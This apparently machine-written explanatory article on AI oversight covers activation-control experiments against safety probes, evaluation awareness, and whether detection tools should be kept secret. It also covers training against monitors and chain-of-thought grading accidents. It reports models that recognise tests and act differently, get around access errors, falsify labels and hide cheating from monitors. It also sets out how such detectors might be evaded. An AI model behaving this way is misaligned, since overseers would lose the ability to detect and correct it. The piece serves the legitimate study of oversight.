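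The researchers then made ten models repeat a fixed sentence, so that only the processing of the sentence could change. They compared sessions that reported the true scores with sessions that reported random ones:

control = (true − random, when asked to raise the score) − (true − random, when asked to lower it),

where "true" and "random" stand for the model's average actual score in each kind of session. Scores can drift during a long conversation for reasons unrelated to the feedback, and any drift that is the same under both instructions cancels out. After 30 turns, three models showed control of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

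Next, the team replaced the score with the output of safety monitors, probes for properties such as deceptiveness and untruthfulness. The fixed sentences were ones the monitors flagged. Only one of eight models showed any control, raising the score by about one point. On average across the monitors, no model lowered its score when asked. Letting the models reason in writing first had no lasting effect. The monitors' scores drifted by tens of points during a session, whether the feedback was true or random, and an examiner could easily mistake this drift for evasion.

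In half of the conditions, the researchers told the model how its score worked. For the monitors, they named the concept, explained what a high score meant and suggested a mental strategy for changing it. This did not help, and asking three of the models to lower the score tended to raise it. This is the best evidence that a model can know what a detector measures and still be unable to defeat it. The setup was also unusually favourable to the models, since a deployed agent would probably never see its score. But the models had only 9 to 32 billion parameters, and more capable ones might do better.

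Models have more control over simple concepts that have nothing to do with their task. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as bread. Every model could strengthen its representation of the concept when asked. Most could also return it to about the level it had when nobody had mentioned bread, and could set it to four strengths in roughly the right order. None could confine the change to a particular layer, and their timing was imprecise. In these simple tasks, models could hide a concept from several kinds of activation-reading tool, though imperfectly.

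The results are compatible with those of Baldelli and colleagues. Bread was present only because the instruction mentioned it, so a model could ignore it and still copy the sentence. The models could not lower the monitor's score for a false sentence, which is false whatever they are told to think about. A hidden plan is probably more like the false sentence, because the model has to use the plan to act on it, although neither study tested this.

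It is also unclear whether control improves as models become more capable. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the best score on Kowalski and colleagues' combined measure, at 0.538 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within most model families, newer models scored lower. But in two models whose earlier training stages were available, control rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although neither was trained for it. Lindsey found that Claude models also represented a word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to, but still more strongly than when it wasn't mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction, so a model may not need a direct order to change its activations.

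Knowing about a tool seems to help a model more when the tool relies on what the model writes. OpenAI found that telling GPT-6 Astra about a chain-of-thought monitor could change its written reasoning and occasionally let it avoid detection. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt instructions alone can mislead some audit methods, including some that read activations. But a model acting alone would probably lack the repeated feedback that helped the researchers find those instructions.

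A published description of September's detector is therefore a smaller threat to it than training a model against its results. The description is still a threat, especially if a model can use it to change its visible behaviour.

### Noticing a test

A model can recognise a test without knowing anything about the tool. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI also uses a broader term, "metagaming", for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how a grader will score the answer.

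Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for behavioural tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested only has to behave well until the test ends. A test designed after the model was trained is no better than an old one if the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations it thinks are real, and never when it recognises a test. The chance that it behaves well in all of 300 tests is about 0.2% if it recognises none of them, 5% if it recognises half, and 55% if it recognises nine in ten.

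The table shows how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The first three rows come from tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for deception and sabotage. The other rows cover coding work at OpenAI. For the simulation, OpenAI took real tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had each new model take over partway through.

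| Model | Setting | Share mentioning a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| Several earlier models | The original coding work | 0.76% |

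In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had only three days for its testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated.

Realistic tests reduce the problem. In the simulated coding work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a possible test, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied natural language autoencoders to Claude Opus 4.6, they found signs of such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven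 of those ten the model never mentioned it.

It is also uncertain how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour. Suspecting a test might even make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated security exercises, and often considered that it might be in a simulation. This is less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, but the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

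Behavioural tests built after training can still find problems. OpenAI designed two such tests for Astra. In the first, a second model had just refused permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In the second, the obstacle was a warning such as an access error, and Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The second result is direct evidence of unwanted behaviour, but the first is harder to interpret because Astra might have behaved differently if the refusal had come up in real work.

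Reading activations does not fully solve this problem, because if a model recognises a staged test and never forms a harmful plan, its activations during that test won't contain one. Activation tools have the greatest advantage on records of real use, where the model had less reason to suspect a test and can't now change what it did. In staged tests, an examiner can also check the activations for signs that the model recognises the test, and give less weight to good behaviour wherever those signs appear.

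### Should new tools be secret?

One response would be to stop models from reading about detection tools. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post about the defender's advantage argued that once a tool is online, people should assume in the worst case that a misaligned superintelligence has it, because developers will probably train such an AI on the whole internet. The AI would then know how the tool works, what its examiners expect to see and how to manipulate the result. The commenter proposed sharing this research through an encrypted library, or one with no connection to the internet.

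The warning applies mainly to future models and to agents that can search the web. A paper published in September can't affect weights frozen in January, and an isolated copy of the model won't have access to it unless an examiner puts it in the prompt. The experiments on activation control also suggest that information about how a tool works doesn't necessarily enable a model to manipulate it, at least for the small models tested so far. The commenter had a superintelligence in mind, which might be able to both learn how the tool works and manipulate it.

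Secrecy also has a serious drawback, because outsiders can't find the faults in a tool they don't have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders in May 2026, with code and trained versions for open models. By August, Kowalski and colleagues had tested the method alongside other published tools and reported weaknesses that matter to any company relying on these tools. Open publication also let Aoki and colleagues, and then Baldelli and colleagues, correct the first claims about activation control. Defences against adversarial examples have usually looked much stronger in their designers' tests than in other people's, and a secret detector would be tested only by its designers. The public would also have to trust a company's account of what a clean result meant.

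Hobbhahn suggested sharing some results only with a select group because publishing them might help people build more capable AI. The same arrangement could also let outside experts test a detector before its description reaches the internet. The research group could also run its detector on the January weights and the old logs before publishing. This would only delay other researchers' access to the method.

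Another compromise is to publish the method but keep some details private, much as cryptographers publish an encryption algorithm but not the keys. For a behavioural test, examiners could withhold the scenarios, since a model that has read them may recognise them, and replace any that leak. For a probe, they could withhold the exact weights and the choice of layer, although a hostile developer who knew the method might build a close enough copy to practise against.

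Developers can also control what a model reads during training. If they train it without live internet access, it can't look up a new detector and will read about it only if the material they supply describes it. They could try to filter out such descriptions, but would probably miss some summaries and discussions. The restriction also ends with training, so a released agent with web search could still find the paper describing the detector.

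## What a later tool is worth and how use reduces it

A clean result from September's detector on the January model's successor is weaker evidence if the detector's results influenced how the company trained that successor, even if no model ever reads about the detector. How much weaker depends on what the company did with the results.

### Validation and training

A company can use a detector for validation, by testing finished models and discarding those that fail, or for training, by adjusting a model's weights until it passes. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott used an example to argue that the two are very different, even though both favour models that pass. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his example.

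Suppose a company has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. The company also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass without making it aligned.

If the company keeps the test out of training, it can train a model using a random idea from the list, discard the model if it fails, and try another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

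If the company instead penalises models during training for failing the test, that small change to the weights is probably the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Nearly every misaligned model would then pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10%, as MacDermott acknowledges, is a guess about the effect of training.

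MacDermott compares this to looking for someone who speaks French by asking people to translate a sentence. A stranger stopped in the street can probably translate it only if they speak French. But if the sentence is on a poster around the corner, even people who don't speak French can look up the translation before they arrive.

The effect of any such test is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass).

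In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the test multiplies them by 9, which makes them even, a 50% chance. A second test of the same quality multiplies them by 9 again, to 9 to 1, a 90% chance, if the two tests' errors are independent. If the second test is wrong about exactly the same models as the first, the chance stays at 50%.

Validation also costs more, because the company has to pay for the models it discards. The table shows how many models it would have to train, on average, to get one that passes. The last row is MacDermott's example of a weak test, where only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. The 90% and 45% pass rates in that row are invented.

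| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Models that pass | Models trained per pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, one test | 10% | 18% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Validation, two independent tests | 10% | 9% | 11.1 | 90% |
| Training against an easily fooled test | 10% | Nearly all | About 1 | About 10% |
| Validation, weak test | 1% | 45% | 2.2 | 2% |

A later tool is always in the validation case for an older model, so a clean result from the September detector on the January model should be as informative as the detector's accuracy allows. But that accuracy is in doubt. Anthropic argued in April 2026 that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research has questioned that assessment's reliability. If the truth is closer to the table's last row, keeping a test out of training preserves very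 little of its value.

### When the ideas fail together

The example also assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. One reader objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together, because many would work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none would if it turns out to be hard.

Passing a test means less after repeated failures, because each failure is evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half the ideas for aligning a model work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. On average, 10% of models are aligned, and a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only about a 6% chance of being aligned. A company that keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 18% of the time.

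A longer reply to MacDermott disputed the conclusion that developers should always keep a good test out of training. Using a test in training may make it less informative, but may also produce more aligned models. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, the company would still do better than the 50% it gets from validation. If the share rose only to 30%, and the test now multiplied the odds by 2 instead of 9, the chance of getting an aligned model would be 46%, slightly worse than with validation.

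The reply suggests that training against a test might help most early on, while the model is too weak to fool the test and its values are still forming. FAR.AI's experiments with lie detectors support part of this, since training against accurate detectors sometimes produced honest models. The reply also points out that no company will keep discarding ten-billion-dollar training runs. A company that can afford only one run has an 82% chance of ending up with a model that fails, and may then release it anyway. The reply recommends using good tests on cheap, disposable runs to find out which training ideas are bad.

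This matters for what the company does if the September detector raises an alarm, but it doesn't affect the January model, which is already aligned or misaligned.

### Choosing each attempt by its score

MacDermott's imaginary company picks its next idea at random. Real developers look at which earlier attempts scored well and try something similar, so the test gradually influences their choices even if no model trains on it. MacDermott accepts this, but expects it to be a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

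Statisticians have studied the same problem in ordinary data analysis. An analyst typically builds a predictor on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest, called the holdout set. The measurement is reliable if the analyst uses the holdout set once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how inaccurate it can be if the analyst uses the set twice.

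They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss. No predictor could really be right more than half the time. They put half of the records in a training set and half in a holdout set, then followed a common procedure:

1. They measured how strongly each of the 10,000 variables was correlated with the label in each set.
2. They kept the variables whose correlations had the same sign in both sets and were larger than about 0.01, the typical size of a chance correlation here.
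3. They combined the 500 strongest of these variables into a predictor by letting each one vote.
4. They measured the predictor's accuracy on the same holdout set.

The measured accuracy was over 63%. About 500 variables would pass the second step by luck, with an average correlation of roughly 0.015 in the holdout set. Together they shift the vote by about 7.6 in the right direction, against a random spread of √500, or 22.4, so the vote is correct with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), which is 63%. This apparent skill comes entirely from using the holdout set to choose the variables.

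A training team could make the same mistake with a detector. Suppose it tries hundreds of small changes to its training data and keeps each one that seems to lower the detector's score on a fixed set of test conversations. Many of those changes may do nothing, but together they could produce a model that gets low scores on those conversations and is no better than before on others.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, a program that limits what the analyst learns. When the analyst asks about a quantity, the program compares its average in the training set with its average in the holdout set. If the two are close, the program reports only that. If they differ, it reports the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the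 holdout set, as long as the number that use up the budget grows no faster than roughly the square of that size.

That may be less generous than it sounds. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that an analyst who explores freely may propose many bad hypotheses, which would quickly make the reusable holdout unusable. Detectors of hidden goals also rely on far fewer examples than most scientific datasets contain.

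Each yes-or-no answer an analyst receives can double the risk of a misleading result. There are 2ᵏ possible sets of k answers, so the analyst has at most 2ᵏ possible next steps. If each step, chosen in advance, had a probability of at most β of giving a misleading result, the step the analyst actually takes has a probability of at most 2ᵏ × β. With β at one in a million, the risk after ten answers is at most about 0.1%. After twenty, the calculation guarantees nothing, because the limit exceeds 100%. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to give a training team a pass or a fail rather than a detailed score, and to do so rarely.

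*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who sees repeated tweaking as a version of the multiple comparisons problem in statistics. If 10% of misaligned models pass a test, and a company tests ten misaligned models whose results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts, so a company willing to accept a 5% risk over ten attempts would need a test that misaligned models pass only 0.5% of the time. Millidge also suggests keeping some interpretability tools out of training and aborting the whole process if any of them raises an alarm.

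These corrections account for chance in which examples were chosen. They don't help if a detector measures the wrong thing, because a fresh set of conversations wouldn't reveal that error either.

Anthropic describes a procedure meant to limit the problem. Its monitoring, audits and checks on deployed models are a held-out outer layer. When one of them finds a fault, researchers build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and test possible fixes only on that evaluation. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Fixing blackmail in test scenarios this way took several months. Anthropic left some other faults alone because it didn't understand their causes well enough.

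Anthropic also acknowledges that the outer layer's findings influence training indirectly. One of its stress tests shows why repeated feedback is a concern. A single attempt to disguise cheating never got it below the monitor's threshold for a severe issue, but repeated attempts with feedback did so for about 40% of the kinds of cheating tested. Anthropic considers the test with repeated feedback unrealistically hostile because it doesn't train against the monitor.

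### The dispute over training on detectors

Some people would forbid training on any tool that examines how a model reaches its answers. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on final outputs, because they need those tools to detect misbehavior. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the milder recommendation that developers should, other things being equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

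Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, defended the strict position, arguing that developers need a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. If the developer trains on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide the signs, and the developer has no held-out detector left to distinguish the two. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes hiding, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

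Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher and forecaster, thinks training a model to imitate a trusted model's reasoning is probably fairly safe but won't produce the most capable systems. Rewarding only results produces a lot of cheating, but people can see it in the chain of thought. Kokotajlo advises against mixing the two, because a model rewarded both for results and for innocent-looking reasoning has a reason to cheat and hide it.

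In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues for studying the forbidden methods, starting from the point that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. By convention, developers base that stand-in on a model's behaviour and not its internals, but Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it thought someone was watching.

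Nanda also thinks the risk depends on the purpose. Using a probe to make a model adapt better to a user's language should do little harm to later audits, while using one to discourage cheating might weaken deception detectors in general. He also questions how much would be lost, since he thinks nobody yet has a lie detector worth trusting. Schoen would presumably answer that a tool can't become trustworthy if developers have trained against it first.

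*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for training against a varied set of detectors while holding others back. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code. When they penalised the model using both an output monitor and a reasoning monitor, it could not use its reasoning to do better without alerting the reasoning monitor. The post also cites research by Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that rewarding certain kinds of reasoning made models harder to monitor when that reward conflicted with the reward for the final answer. They expected no such harm when the two rewards were unrelated or pointed the same way.

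The post recommends fixing the cause of a fault over penalising every instance of it. If a monitor catches a model cheating on a programming task, the developer might repair the task so that cheating no longer earns a reward. Training on that task would then not favour better-hidden cheating. The developer can also discard the affected examples, or write a general principle that covers the fault and train the model to reason about that principle.

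One commenter replied that held-out tests are standard throughout machine learning, and that anyone who gives one up should admit the situation is desperate. The post's author agreed that held-out tests are valuable but doubted they are essential. The author noted that parents don't usually avoid teaching a child how to behave just to keep a fair test of the child's character.

The comparison with parents is weaker for a model that may be hiding something, because parents usually have years of other evidence. Schoen has the better argument about products, where a mistake could remove the evidence needed to notice it. Developers can't know which detectors still work after training without experiments on models that nobody will deploy, so Nanda has the better argument about research. A company that trained against every detector it had would be relying entirely on tools not yet invented, and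 the spillover experiments suggest that some of those could be weaker from the start.

### Accidental training on chains of thought

Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally graded chains of thought, which shows how easily a decision to keep a detector out of training can fail. In December 2025, only months before the 2026 disclosures, Anthropic added a note to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The table combines the two companies' disclosures with Redwood Research's account of the earlier incidents at Anthropic.

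| Model | Extent | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Oversight had access to chains of thought, apparently because priorities were unclear | None given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | Under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training | None given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of reinforcement learning episodes | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Same error as Mythos Preview | Unknown |
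| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Affected grader used in 1.5% of trajectories | Monitorability score fairly constant |
| GPT-5.4 Instant | Some reinforcement learning | Monitorability score unaffected when OpenAI repeated the training |

Anthropic traced the 8% to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It thinks the error plausibly affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. It found that replacing the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its performance in mathematics, so the model was probably not using a private code there. But this test doesn't show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its written reasoning.

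OpenAI had more measurement tools because it had introduced evaluations of chain-of-thought monitorability in December 2025. It also found that letting the grader see the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the rewards. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

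The remaining concern is that the accident may have suppressed rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 per million of all trajectories, and the grader marked it down only then. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, and its overall monitorability score would hardly change. Redwood Research put the chance that the accident had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%. Outsiders can't easily narrow this estimate, because the total amount of training is a commercial secret and even a tiny fraction of it may exceed what most published experiments used.

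Some of these errors were easy to catch. Redwood Research suggested checking 100 random examples of what the reward system received. That check would have caught an error affecting 8% of examples in all but about one in 4,000 attempts, an error affecting 1.5% of them 78% of the time, and one affecting 0.01% only 1% of the time. The smallest error would therefore have needed an automated check. Redwood estimated that setting up a process to catch such faults fairly reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Its post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, but OpenAI later disclosed its own.

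Preventing these accidents would not fully protect the chain of thought. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out. Training on final answers can also change the reasoning that precedes them. Redwood Research guesses that effects like these did more than the accidents to make Claude models less open in their reasoning than OpenAI's.

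### Whether detection comes before harm

A detector that works perfectly in September is of limited use if the January model did its damage in June. A simple model of this race assumes that useful tools and serious harm both arrive at random, at constant monthly rates a and b. The probability that neither has happened by month t is e^(−(a + b)t), and the probability that the tool arrives first is

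∫ a × e^(−(a + b)t) dt = a / (a + b), taken over all t from 0 onwards.

If tools arrive at a rate of 5% a month and harm at 2%, the chance that detection comes first is 5/7, or 71%. The first of the two comes after about 14 months on average. These rates are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Detection comes first |
|---|---|
| Tools 5% a month, harm 2% | 71% |
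| Each new tool has a separate 40% chance of catching the trait | 50% |
| No tool can catch half of such models, and each catches 80% of the rest | 33% |
| The company needs three months to act on an alarm | 67% |
| Restrictions on use halve the rate of harm | 83% |

Doubling the rate at which tools arrive would also raise the figure to 83%, but restricting a model's use may be easier, since nobody can plan when a tool will be invented. Retiring the model helps too. If the company withdraws and archives it after a year, detection comes first 41% of the time, harm comes first 16% of the time, and neither has happened by then in the other 43%. Researchers can then keep examining the archived model without the risk of harm from its use.

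The calculation assumes constant rates, which is unrealistic. Harm might be most likely in the first weeks, before anyone has learned how a model fails, or much later, if the model is waiting for an opportunity. A burst of research could also produce several tools at once. The calculation is most misleading for an irreversible catastrophe, where the 29% matters far more than the average result. When smaller harms recur, a late discovery can still prevent later ones.

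### Keeping old weights

Late detection is possible only if somebody has kept the model. Storing a model costs little compared with training it. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anthropic's promise to keep its released models' weights lasts only as long as the company does. A trusted third party could hold a copy that would outlast the company, but each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights.

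The weights are more useful with records such as the training data, the reward code, the hidden instructions used in deployment, and versions saved during training. Suppose the September detector finds a hidden goal, and the company has 1,000 saved versions from January's training. If the goal appeared once and then stayed, the company could find when it appeared in about ten tests by repeatedly checking the middle version and halving the range. It could then look at what the model was learning at that point, and check whether any successor had trained on the same material or on the January model's outputs.

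Outsiders would also need to know that the archived weights are the ones people used. In January, the company could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the weights. Anyone with access to the archive could repeat the calculation in September, and even a tiny change to the weights would give a different string. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the company would give up almost nothing by publishing it.

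### Could later tools deter misbehaviour?

The prospect of later examination might deter a model from acting on a hidden goal. Suppose the model thinks January's tools have a 5% chance of catching it and later tools have an independent 40% chance. The later tools raise its estimated chance of getting caught from 5% to 43%. That would deter the cautious model described earlier, which acts only if this chance is below 10%.

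Using the threat of a later examination to deter a model assumes that late discovery is as bad for the model as early discovery. If its plan would already have succeeded by then, or if it cares only about the current task, it may have little to lose. The model also has to believe that the examination will happen. Even if it is deterred, it still has its hidden goal, so it could start misbehaving once it no longer expects to be examined.

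The prospect of later detection can't deter gradient-based training, which responds only to scores it receives during training. It seems more likely to deter people. A developer tempted to plant a trait or skip a safety check might hesitate if independent examiners will have the weights and training records years later. For that to work, the developer must be unable to destroy the weights and records, and late discovery must have real consequences, such as legal liability.

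### Evidence that would persuade outsiders

Suppose the September detector raises an alarm about the January model, which is still earning the company a lot of money. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that such an alarm alone is unlikely to lead to an expensive response. A probe might give suspicious scores whenever the model works on safety research, or a tool might translate the model's activations into a malicious plan. Even if the method had strong scientific support, Greenblatt expects that most of the people who would have to approve the response would remain unconvinced and would want to see the model do something they could recognise as wrong.

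Some evidence suggests that findings from inside a model can at least attract attention. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that interpretability tools found that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Still, publicising a finding is much easier than persuading a company to withdraw a product because of it. A reader of Greenblatt's essay took it as a challenge to researchers to explain their evidence better. That might help if the false alarm rates were also low and well measured.

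Greenblatt therefore sees such a tool as mainly useful for finding behaviour that people can judge for themselves. The September detector could pick out a few suspicious conversations from millions of old logs, or help an examiner find an input that makes the January model do something plainly harmful. Because the weights are frozen, other people could run the same input on their own copy and see the result. Greenblatt warns that examiners must not search too hard, since enough effort might make any model look misaligned. They could guard against this by running the same search on models they have good reason to trust and reporting how often it produces similar results.

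A detector could also change what people do even if it didn't convince everyone. Staff who believed the alarm could restrict the model's access to sensitive systems or watch it more closely, provided the burden was small. The detector could also help them interpret ambiguous behaviour, such as whether a failed experiment was sabotage or a mistake. A detection could also trigger a commitment made in advance. Greenblatt imagines a binding contract that takes effect if a detector finds misalignment, which would amount to a bet between people who are more worried about misalignment and people who are less worried.

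Such a contract would be easiest to agree on before anybody knew which model would fail. In January, the company could promise to suspend any model that a future detector flags, provided the detector has met stated true and false positive rates on test models chosen by outsiders. The promise would not need to name a tool, so it could cover one invented in September. It would still rely on the test models resembling real ones. If few models were harmful, even a good detector would flag some harmless ones, and the company would have to agree in advance to suspend those too.
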